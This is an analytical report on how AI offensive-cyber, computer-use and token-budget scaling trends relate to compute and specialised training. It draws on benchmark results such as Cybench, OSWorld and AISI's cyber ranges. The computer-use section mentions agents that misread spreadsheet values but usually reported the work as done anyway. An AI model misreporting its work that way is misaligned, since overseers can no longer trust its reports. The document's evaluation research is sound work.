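*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) began a second series by applying METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. This work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, and to a larger study with ten security professionals (Peters, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*). *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes the larger study's main results. At 50% reliability, the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

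| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8× |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9× |
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3× |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3× |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2× |

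The two studies' doubling times are more comparable than their horizons. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025. Lyptus reports about 3 hours for models released about eight months later. That is thirty times longer, but a five-month doubling time would only have tripled the horizon, so much of the difference must come from the method. Peters lists single-shot evaluation among the limitations of the earlier study, while The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus used a budget of two million tokens. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours.

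Cyber and software horizons both started growing faster around the time reasoning models arrived. At 80% reliability, they grew at similar speeds, doubling every 4.7 and 4.2 months respectively. The speeds differ more at 50% reliability, where METR's software horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, nearly twice as fast as Lyptus's cyber horizon. The shared acceleration suggests shared causes, though compute need not be the main one.

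Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are fairly close behind closed models. Lyptus estimated that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models, which is one doubling time, so its horizon was roughly half as long as theirs. AISI found that the newer GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

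### Model size and security training in Qwen3

Separating the effect of compute from that of security training requires testing models of several sizes from one family on the same tasks, with and without that training. A team at Amazon ran two such experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. CTF competitors often publish accounts of how they solved a task, but the vulnerable systems have usually gone offline. So the researchers had one copy of DeepSeek-V3 play the competitor while another imitated the computer's replies. The second copy could read the published solution and give small hints. After discarding attempts that failed, were badly formatted or were too long for training, the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on the remaining 9,464 trajectories.

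For the second experiment, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, rebuilt 658 old challenges as working environments. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attempted the challenges in these environments, and the researchers kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, 486 in total.

Both experiments used the same 323 tasks: 91 at high-school level, 192 at university level and the 40 from Cybench. The agents had the same scaffold and at most 40 turns. The compute figures below assume that each model was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens.

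| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Score before fine-tuning | After 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories | After 9,464 Cyber-Zero trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Before fine-tuning, the 32B model scores 8.7 points higher than the 8B model, with four times the compute. Cyber-Zero training adds between 9.0 and 11.4 points at every size, so the fine-tuned 8B model scores slightly higher than the 32B model without fine-tuning. CTF-Dojo training adds 5.6 points to each of the two smaller models and 9.9 to the largest, with a twentieth as many examples as Cyber-Zero.

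The same figures give a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(log-odds gained from fine-tuning / log-odds gained per tenfold compute)

Before fine-tuning, going from the 8B to the 32B model raises the log-odds by 0.61, or about 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute. Fine-tuning with Cyber-Zero raises the 8B model's log-odds by 0.68, equivalent to a 4.7-fold increase in compute. The equivalent compute increase is 3.1-fold for the 14B model and 3.7-fold for the 32B model. For CTF-Dojo, it is between 2.1-fold and 3.2-fold.

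The fine-tuning took very little compute. No trajectory was longer than 32,768 tokens and the models trained on the set twice, so Cyber-Zero used at most 620 million training tokens, less than 1/50,000 of 36 trillion.

After fine-tuning, the 32B model still led the 8B model, by 10 points with Cyber-Zero and by 13 with CTF-Dojo. Both leads were slightly larger than before fine-tuning. Security training mostly reduced the compute needed to reach a given score without reducing the gain from model size, so a developer could benefit from both security training and a larger model.

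These slopes are rough. Before fine-tuning, the 14B and 32B models differed by only six solved tasks, and on Cybench the 14B model solved five tasks while the 32B model solved two. With so few tasks, the slope could easily be off by about a third by chance.

Distillation also makes the compute figures hard to interpret. They exclude the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and to generate its successful attempts, which the Qwen3 models learned to imitate. Distillation within the Qwen3 family may have raised the smaller models' scores too. A student model can also outscore its teacher, as when Cyber-Zero raised the 32B model's score to 33.4%, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 30.3% on the same tasks. This is possible because the researchers kept only successful attempts, and because the published solutions contained human knowledge that the teacher lacked. In CTF-Dojo, adding such solutions to the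 prompt raised the average number of challenges that models solved from 168 to 217.

On the university-level tasks, the fine-tuned 14B model solved 7.7% on one attempt, while the original solved 3.0% with two. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to five. This suggests that fine-tuning taught the model something new, because if it had only made the model more consistent, the original should have caught up with repeated attempts.

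Training on software repair did not carry over to cyber-offence tasks. SWE-agent-LM 32B, a Qwen 2.5 model specialised for fixing code, scored 12.7%, against 23.2% for the ordinary 32B model. The 7B version solved nothing because it no longer followed the instructions properly. Cyber-Zero training raised its score to 16.7%, almost the same as the 16.8% of an ordinary 7B model with that training, so the specialisation had probably hidden its ability more than destroyed it. Frontier models train on a much wider range of tasks, so such a large gap between software and cyber scores is less likely among them.

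### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. These organisations used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the model's ability to find flaws in software and to exploit flaws that are already known.

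Most of the benchmark evidence concerns exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer benchmarks on which models still had room to improve.

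The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked open-source software, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's clearer advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both save a good deal of human work, even if the model finds no more real flaws than earlier ones did.

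AISI tested the model separately and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level CTF tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview only weeks later, and that GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a cyber catastrophe. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, but did better on a range of CTF tasks.

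Epoch AI replies that many of these comparisons used either an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In the same report, GPT-5.5 finished it 3 times.

The reply is convincing about exploitation, where the newer benchmarks show a large gap. The range results add little support, since 6 and 3 successes in ten attempts could easily differ by chance. Both models were well above AISI's 4.7-month trend, but AISI couldn't tell how far above, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even with 2.5 million tokens.

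### Whether size explains the jump

Mythos Preview's general capability jumped as well. Anthropic calculated that the model was 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the AECI, Anthropic's general capability index, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That puts the model about five months ahead of the trend, within the range of 3 to 13 months on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two trends are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's covers only its own models, but there is no sign in them that cyber ability alone jumped.

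A larger model could explain this jump. If ten times as much compute adds about 7.5 index points, as in the earlier conversion from time horizons, 5.8 extra points would take about six times as much compute as the trend implied. Mythos Preview belongs to a larger family than Opus and cost about five times as much to use. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the trend, so any new methods used in it did not produce a similar jump in a smaller model.

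The next Opus model, Opus 4.8, fits this pattern on cyber tasks. It finished 16.6% of runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.

But the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is hard to explain by size alone. They presumably had the same number of parameters, yet the early one was close to GPT-5.5 and the later one was far ahead in exploitation, so the later stages of training must have added a lot. Anthropic attributed the general jump to human research and withheld the details. That research could have included new training methods as well as the work of building a larger model.

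It is also unclear how much compute Mythos Preview took to train, as Anthropic has given no figure. Some outsiders guessed 10²⁷ FLOP, but they did so before Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that many of those models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training late, as nostalgebraist suggests for the company's general speed-up. Either this or a larger model would raise cyber and general scores together, so the close match between the two jumps doesn't show which was responsible. The contrast with Opus 4.7 makes size the more likely main cause, along with whatever changed between the early and later versions.

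Elsewhere, small models sometimes do surprisingly well. In Peters's 2025 study, OpenAI's o4-mini slightly outperformed o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both larger flagship models. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests whether models can find and patch security bugs, and its November results are remarkably close together:

| Model | Score | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder (first place) | 80.4% | $3.66 |
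| GPT-6 Sol | 78.0% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.3% | $3.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76.3% | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.5% | $1.25 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 75.4% | $0.05 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's larger model, Opus 5.5, which scored 74.6%. Haiku used 19.5 million tokens per test, over five times as many as GPT-6 Sol, so smaller models may make up for some of their disadvantage by using more tokens. Finding and patching bugs may also depend less on model size than exploiting them does, which would agree with Epoch AI's reading of Mythos Preview.

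Models that score close together on one benchmark can differ widely on another. GPT-5.6 Sol is only 4 points from first place on CyberBench. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it failed every attempt at AISI's hardest cyber range, which the two Astra models solved in every completed run.

### Why there is no compute law for cyber yet

Fitting a cyber-specific compute law to frontier models requires reliable compute figures. Outsiders' estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of four, as with the earlier Opus 4 models. That error is as large as the whole range of compute in the Qwen3 experiment.

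Developers also don't disclose how much security training each model received. In Qwen3, a small amount improved scores as much as three to five times the compute would. A frontier model may have had far more, or may have had security data in its pretraining, in which case adding more would help less. If the largest models tend to get the most security training, the effect of compute estimated by a regression will include the effect of that training.

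The scores are also measured inconsistently. Some benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index count a single attempt, while others allow 8, 12 or 16. For ExploitGym, a test with 898 real flaws, Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65% because the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its hardest range, but the public versions may refuse such tasks.

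AISI's horizons avoid some of these problems by keeping the scaffold and token budget fixed, but this understates what the newest models can do. AISI finds that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of that budget. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

Extrapolating from a small open model family doesn't work either. Extending the trend for Qwen3 models before fine-tuning to 10²⁶ FLOP gives a predicted score of about 47% on the 323 tasks, more than a quarter of which are at high-school level. Opus 4.6 solved every professional-level Cybench task that Anthropic ran, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Better methods have raised frontier models' scores far above the Qwen3 trend.

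Only the leading developers could run the experiment needed to find a usable law relating training compute to cyber-offence scores. They would need to train several models of different sizes with the same recipe and security data, then test them with equal budgets on tasks that the largest can't yet finish.

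## Computer-use scores across models

Specialised training matters even more for operating a desktop than for hacking. On OSWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for computer use solves about 27% of tasks, while a general model ten times its size solves 5%. Several open model families come in more than one size, which lets researchers compare the effect of such training with the effect of scale.

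### What the screen adds

A coding agent reads and writes text, but a computer-use agent typically works from screenshots. It has to read the screen, find the exact coordinates of the control it needs (called grounding) and carry out a long sequence of clicks, scrolls and key presses.

The best models have become good at grounding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test with high-resolution screenshots, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents still sometimes misread the screen, however. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Most of the lost points came from misread values, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway.

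Grounding, the ability to locate controls on a screen, is of little use without planning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenCUA* that the general model Qwen2.5-VL-32B located controls about as well as one of their own 7B models (46.5% against 45.7% on one test), but solved only 3.9% of OSWorld tasks, against 23% for the 7B model. OpenAI's o3 was weak at grounding instead. It scored 23% alone and 51% in an agent framework where a small grounding model, Jedi-7B, located the controls.

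### From 12% to 86%

When Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced *OSWorld*, the best model solved 12.2% of the tasks and people solved 72.4%. In July 2025 the OSWorld team corrected many tasks and released the result as OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the team's official results, including these:

| Date | Model | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
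| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

Models passed the human score in 2026, but the comparison is inexact. The human testers were college students, some of them probably new to the programs, and they worked on the uncorrected tasks.

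The OSWorld team has since built a much harder test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from messy receipts while new emails arrive. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. Graders check about 27 points per task, so an agent can earn partial credit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, with a partial-credit score of 54.8%.

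Partial scores have risen quickly since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. Full completion is much rarer. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 and a full-completion rate of 41.7%. Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run.

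### What OSWorld's tasks measure

An agent can complete much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface as the benchmark's designers intended. Epoch AI inspected every task and found that about 15% need only a terminal. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a short script also passes the grader.

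In *OpenGCUA* (2026), code execution and other design changes raised GPT-6 Astra's partial score on offline tasks in the newer OSWorld 2.0 test from 67.1% to 75.7%, while using a third as many steps.

About 10% of the original OSWorld tasks have serious errors. In one, the answer key gives a median price of 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the agent is told to zoom out "a little bit", but the grader accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Many other instructions are ambiguous, so an agent that can operate the program may still misunderstand the request.

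The July 2025 update also altered most of the tasks, and the team has changed about another 10% since. Roughly 10% of tasks depend on live websites, whose owners can make a task harder or impossible by redesigning a page.

### How errors add up

Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple mechanism in which errors are independent and a single error fails the task. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it would complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

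| Reliability per step | 6 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 61% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 73% |

The median OSWorld task requires six actions, while Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per OSWorld 2.0 task. An improvement that barely changes a model's OSWorld score can therefore determine its result on OSWorld 2.0.

The formula no longer holds if an agent can recover from its mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of them completes 90% of 50-step tasks instead of 61%, and 53% of 318-step tasks instead of 4%. Repairs use up extra steps, though, and some mistakes are hard to notice or, like sending an email, impossible to undo. In Wang and colleagues' tests, failing to click "Save" turned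 an otherwise correct solution into a failure.

The simple formula comes close to Claude Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld 2.0, but probably by luck. The new tasks take agents about ten times as many steps as the old ones, so a score of 83.5% on the old test predicts 0.835¹⁰ ≈ 16% on the new one, and the actual score was 20.6%. Claude Opus 5 had almost the same score on the old test, 83.4%, but completed 31.4% of the new tasks in a run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. The prediction also depends heavily on how many of the old tasks are faulty. If 10% of them are impossible, Opus 4.8 solved about 93% of the valid ones, and the prediction rises to 47%.

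The failures on OSWorld 2.0 also look systematic. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents carry out individual actions well but forget stated constraints, miss information that arrives during the task and guess when they should ask the user. They use less than 7% of their budget to find and repair their own errors.

Opus 4.8's two scores also give a very rough time horizon. The median task takes a person about two minutes on the old test and 96 minutes on the new one. A logistic curve through the scores of 83.5% and 20.6% at those lengths crosses 50% at about 17 minutes. The earlier Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's mostly software-related tasks, roughly 40 times as long. That ratio is at the lower end of the range METR found for the gap between software and visual computer use.

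### Size and training in open model families

OpenCUA is the most useful model family for separating the effects of size and training, because Wang and colleagues reported how much they trained the models and tested them at several step limits. They started from Alibaba's general vision-language models and trained them on recordings of people using computers, mixed with grounding exercises and general data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning for each recorded step.

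| Model | Tokens in OpenCUA training | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | none | 3.0% | | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | none | 4.4% | | 5.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 200 billion | 24.3% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 95 billion | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 266 billion | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |

At 100 steps, going from 7B to 72B parameters raises the log-odds of success by about 0.8. Part of this gain comes from data, since the 72B model trained on a third more tokens than the 7B model, including 8,000 attempts generated with o3. But the 32B model scored 8 points higher than the 7B model after training on less than half as many tokens, so size itself very likely helps.

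EvoCUA, a later model family from the Chinese company Meituan, has a similar slope. *EvoCUA* (2026) reports scores of 46.1% for the 8B model and 56.7% for the 32B model, both at 50 steps. The larger model is four times the size and scores 0.43 higher in log-odds. That is about 0.7 per tenfold increase in size, compared with about 1.0 for the Qwen3 models on cyber tasks.

Computer-use training raised the 72B model's score from 5% to 45%. That gain, 2.7 in log-odds, is more than three times the gain from a tenfold increase in model size. The training used about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP (estimated as 6 × N × D), or 6% of the compute used to pretrain Qwen3 8B. The general model may have scored low partly because it had little training in the required actions, so the gain shouldn't be converted into an equivalent amount of pretraining. EvoCUA's training added only 15 points to the newer Qwen3-VL-32B, which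 already scored about 42%.

Better training recipes can also make up for a large difference in model size. ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5 scored 27.4%, slightly above the older UI-TARS-72B's 27.1%. EvoCUA-8B narrowly beat OpenCUA-72B at the same step limit. In July 2025 OpenCUA-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, scored 17.7%. Nine months later Holo3-35B-A3B, whose name indicates the same number of active parameters, scored 80.4%, less than 6 points below Claude Fable 5.

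High scores on short tasks don't always carry over to long ones:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-1.5-32B | 62.9% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 21.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 22.3% |

The EvoCUA scores come from tests in *CUA-Master* (2026). The four general models score almost the same on the short tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores nearly twice as high as the others on the long ones. Anthropic may have used more compute or trained the model on longer tasks. The other developers may also have trained more heavily for OSWorld-like tasks, which would raise their scores on the old test without helping much on the new one.

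### Step limits and repeated attempts

Evaluators usually stop OSWorld agents after 15, 50 or 100 steps, and the limit affects some models far more than others:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 leads OpenCUA-72B by 4 points with a limit of 15 steps and by 18 points with a limit of 100. Sonnet 4.5's score rises by 20 points between those limits, or 0.8 in log-odds, which is about the same as the difference between OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-72B.

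Most models gain little after 50 steps. Wang and colleagues explain that most tasks need fewer than 50 actions and that agents often spend the remaining steps in repetitive loops. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 5 sometimes took more than 50 irrelevant steps while completing every part of a task. When *OSWorld-Human* (2025) penalised unnecessary steps, UI-TARS-1.5's score fell from 40.3% to 14.4%.

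On OSWorld 2.0, the step limit can change how models compare. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 partial scores of 46.7% and 20.3% at 150 steps, but 49.5% and 49.1% at 500 steps. Part of the gap at 150 steps comes from how the evaluators counted steps, because GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step and Opus 4.7 could not. Counting tokens instead avoids this particular problem.

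An agent can also make several attempts and submit the most promising one. Agent S3, a scaffold from the company Simular, scored 62.6% with GPT-5 on one attempt and 69.9% when it chose among ten. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 66.0% on one attempt and 72.6% when it chose among ten, with GPT-5 also involved. Epoch AI gave 72.6% as the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025. Forecasters had expected 60%, so about half of their apparent error came from the extra attempts.

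Perfect selection would help more. OpenCUA-72B solves 45.0% of tasks on one attempt, but 53.2% in at least one of three.

### What this does to a regression on compute

A regression that pools published OSWorld scores will mix the effect of compute with the effects of all these differences. Suppose a new model has ten times the compute of an old one, and its developer reports a score at 100 steps, while the old model's score is for 15 steps. If the extra compute and the higher step limit each add 0.8 to the log-odds, the regression's estimate for compute will be 1.6, twice the true effect. For a model that scores 43%, it would predict 79% after a tenfold increase in compute at a fixed step limit, when the correct prediction is 63%.

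Corrections to the tasks can push the estimate in the same direction, because newer models, which tend to be trained with more compute, are tested on fewer impossible tasks. The remaining errors push it the other way, because they cap scores near 90%, so the best models' scores flatten even if their ability keeps growing. If more compute mainly improves a model's coding, its OSWorld score may also rise because scripts can solve some of the tasks, even if the model gets no better at using the screen.

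The same model can score very differently in different test set-ups. OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0% in the official test and 59.3% in *CUA-Master*'s set-up. At the OpenCUA slope, a model would have to be about five times larger to gain that much. Random variation is smaller but not negligible. Most official scores come from a single run on about 361 tasks, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points at a score of 60%.

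Adding step limit, code access and number of attempts to the regression would remove some of the bias, but there would still be no data on how much computer-use training most models received. None of the leaderboards or papers cited here relates closed models' computer-use scores to disclosed training compute. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but didn't say which ones. Because the figure is also only an upper limit, it can't be used to plot the scores of Opus 5 and Fable 5 against training compute.

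## How the token budget changes the score

A larger token budget can raise a score as much as a higher step limit can. AISI estimated the length of the security tasks that the best current models complete 80% of the time. With the same training compute, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

### Reading a capability curve

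Evaluators can draw a capability curve without a separate run for every budget. They let each attempt continue up to a high cap and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task. The score for any smaller budget t is then:

y(t) = share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens

This shortcut assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the smaller cap. METR (2026) points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that agents may too. An agent that doesn't know its budget can't adapt to it, so the low end of its curve may understate what it could do if it knew its budget was small.

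To judge whether the cap was high enough, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the curve is still rising when it ends:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 63% within 10 million. Doubling the budget added 3 points, and log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, so the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget. Because the score is still rising, 63% is a lower bound on what the agent could score with more tokens. If the slope stayed the same, it would score about 73% with 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

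Scores can also plateau because of how the agent works. On four of the five benchmarks in the main experiment, more than 90% of attempts without feedback ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, even though it had tokens left. A different prompt or scaffold might have led the agent to use those tokens.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, expert questions from many fields) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations). Each model made ten attempts at up to 100 tasks per benchmark, half of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. The scaffold was the same throughout.

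They also had to work out the usual budget, which was difficult because 42 of the 61 published sources they checked gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they converted public time and turn limits into tokens by checking how many tokens their own agents had used on reaching those limits.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (top of range) | Cap in the study | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
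|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The last column divides the gain by the logarithm of the increase in budget. Terminal-Bench's budget rose by only 37%, but relative to that increase its score rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap, although McFadyen and colleagues group it with SWE-bench Pro as a benchmark with little left to gain. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain (±11 points), partly because the test had only 12 problems.

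AISI's blog post on the same research reports a much larger gain for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, which start from the most generous limits in public use. Stricter public limits come to about 0.9 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 million on SWE-bench Pro, and most of the improvement happens between the strict and generous limits. The post doesn't specify whether 25% is a relative increase or a difference in points. Average scores at the full budgets were about 66%, so the score at 1 million tokens was roughly 53% if the increase is relative and 42% if it is in points.

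### What newer models do with the tokens

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves tasks that older models never solved (reach), succeeds more often on tasks it can solve (reliability) or needs fewer tokens to solve them (efficiency). McFadyen and colleagues estimated each of the three with a regression on release date and task difficulty. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it at least twice. The table gives the estimated difference between the newest and the oldest model on a task of average difficulty.

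| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| HLE | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |

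Reach improved on every benchmark, and on CTFs, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench it improved most on the harder tasks. Efficiency improved less consistently, though the saving on CTFs was large, and was still 60% on the 27 CTFs that every model could solve. These results are averages, and AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

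Newer models also gained more from each additional token on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's score rose with tokens once it had begun to solve tasks, then compared the models' ranking by slope with their order of release. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly, was 0.94 on AISI's CTFs and 0.60 on both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 0.20 on SWE-bench Pro and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. Testing with a low fixed budget therefore misses some recent progress in cyber-offence, terminal work and mathematics, but there is little sign of this on the other three benchmarks.

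### Security tasks with larger budgets

The clearest gains from larger budgets are in security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI and Irregular each ran on private tasks, using models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newest models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

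Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so each additional point takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

The runs themselves were cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The main expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. To find a sensible budget, Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success at several caps:

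cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

Suppose only 5% of attempts succeed under a $2 cap, and nearly every attempt uses the full $2. Each success then costs about $40. With a $10 cap, half the attempts succeed at an average cost of $4 and the rest fail after using the full $10, so each success costs $14. With a $50 cap, a further 5% of attempts succeed after spending $30 each, but the remaining 45% fail after using the full $50, which raises the cost per success to $47. The $10 cap gives the lowest cost per success, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do at all still needs the $50 cap.

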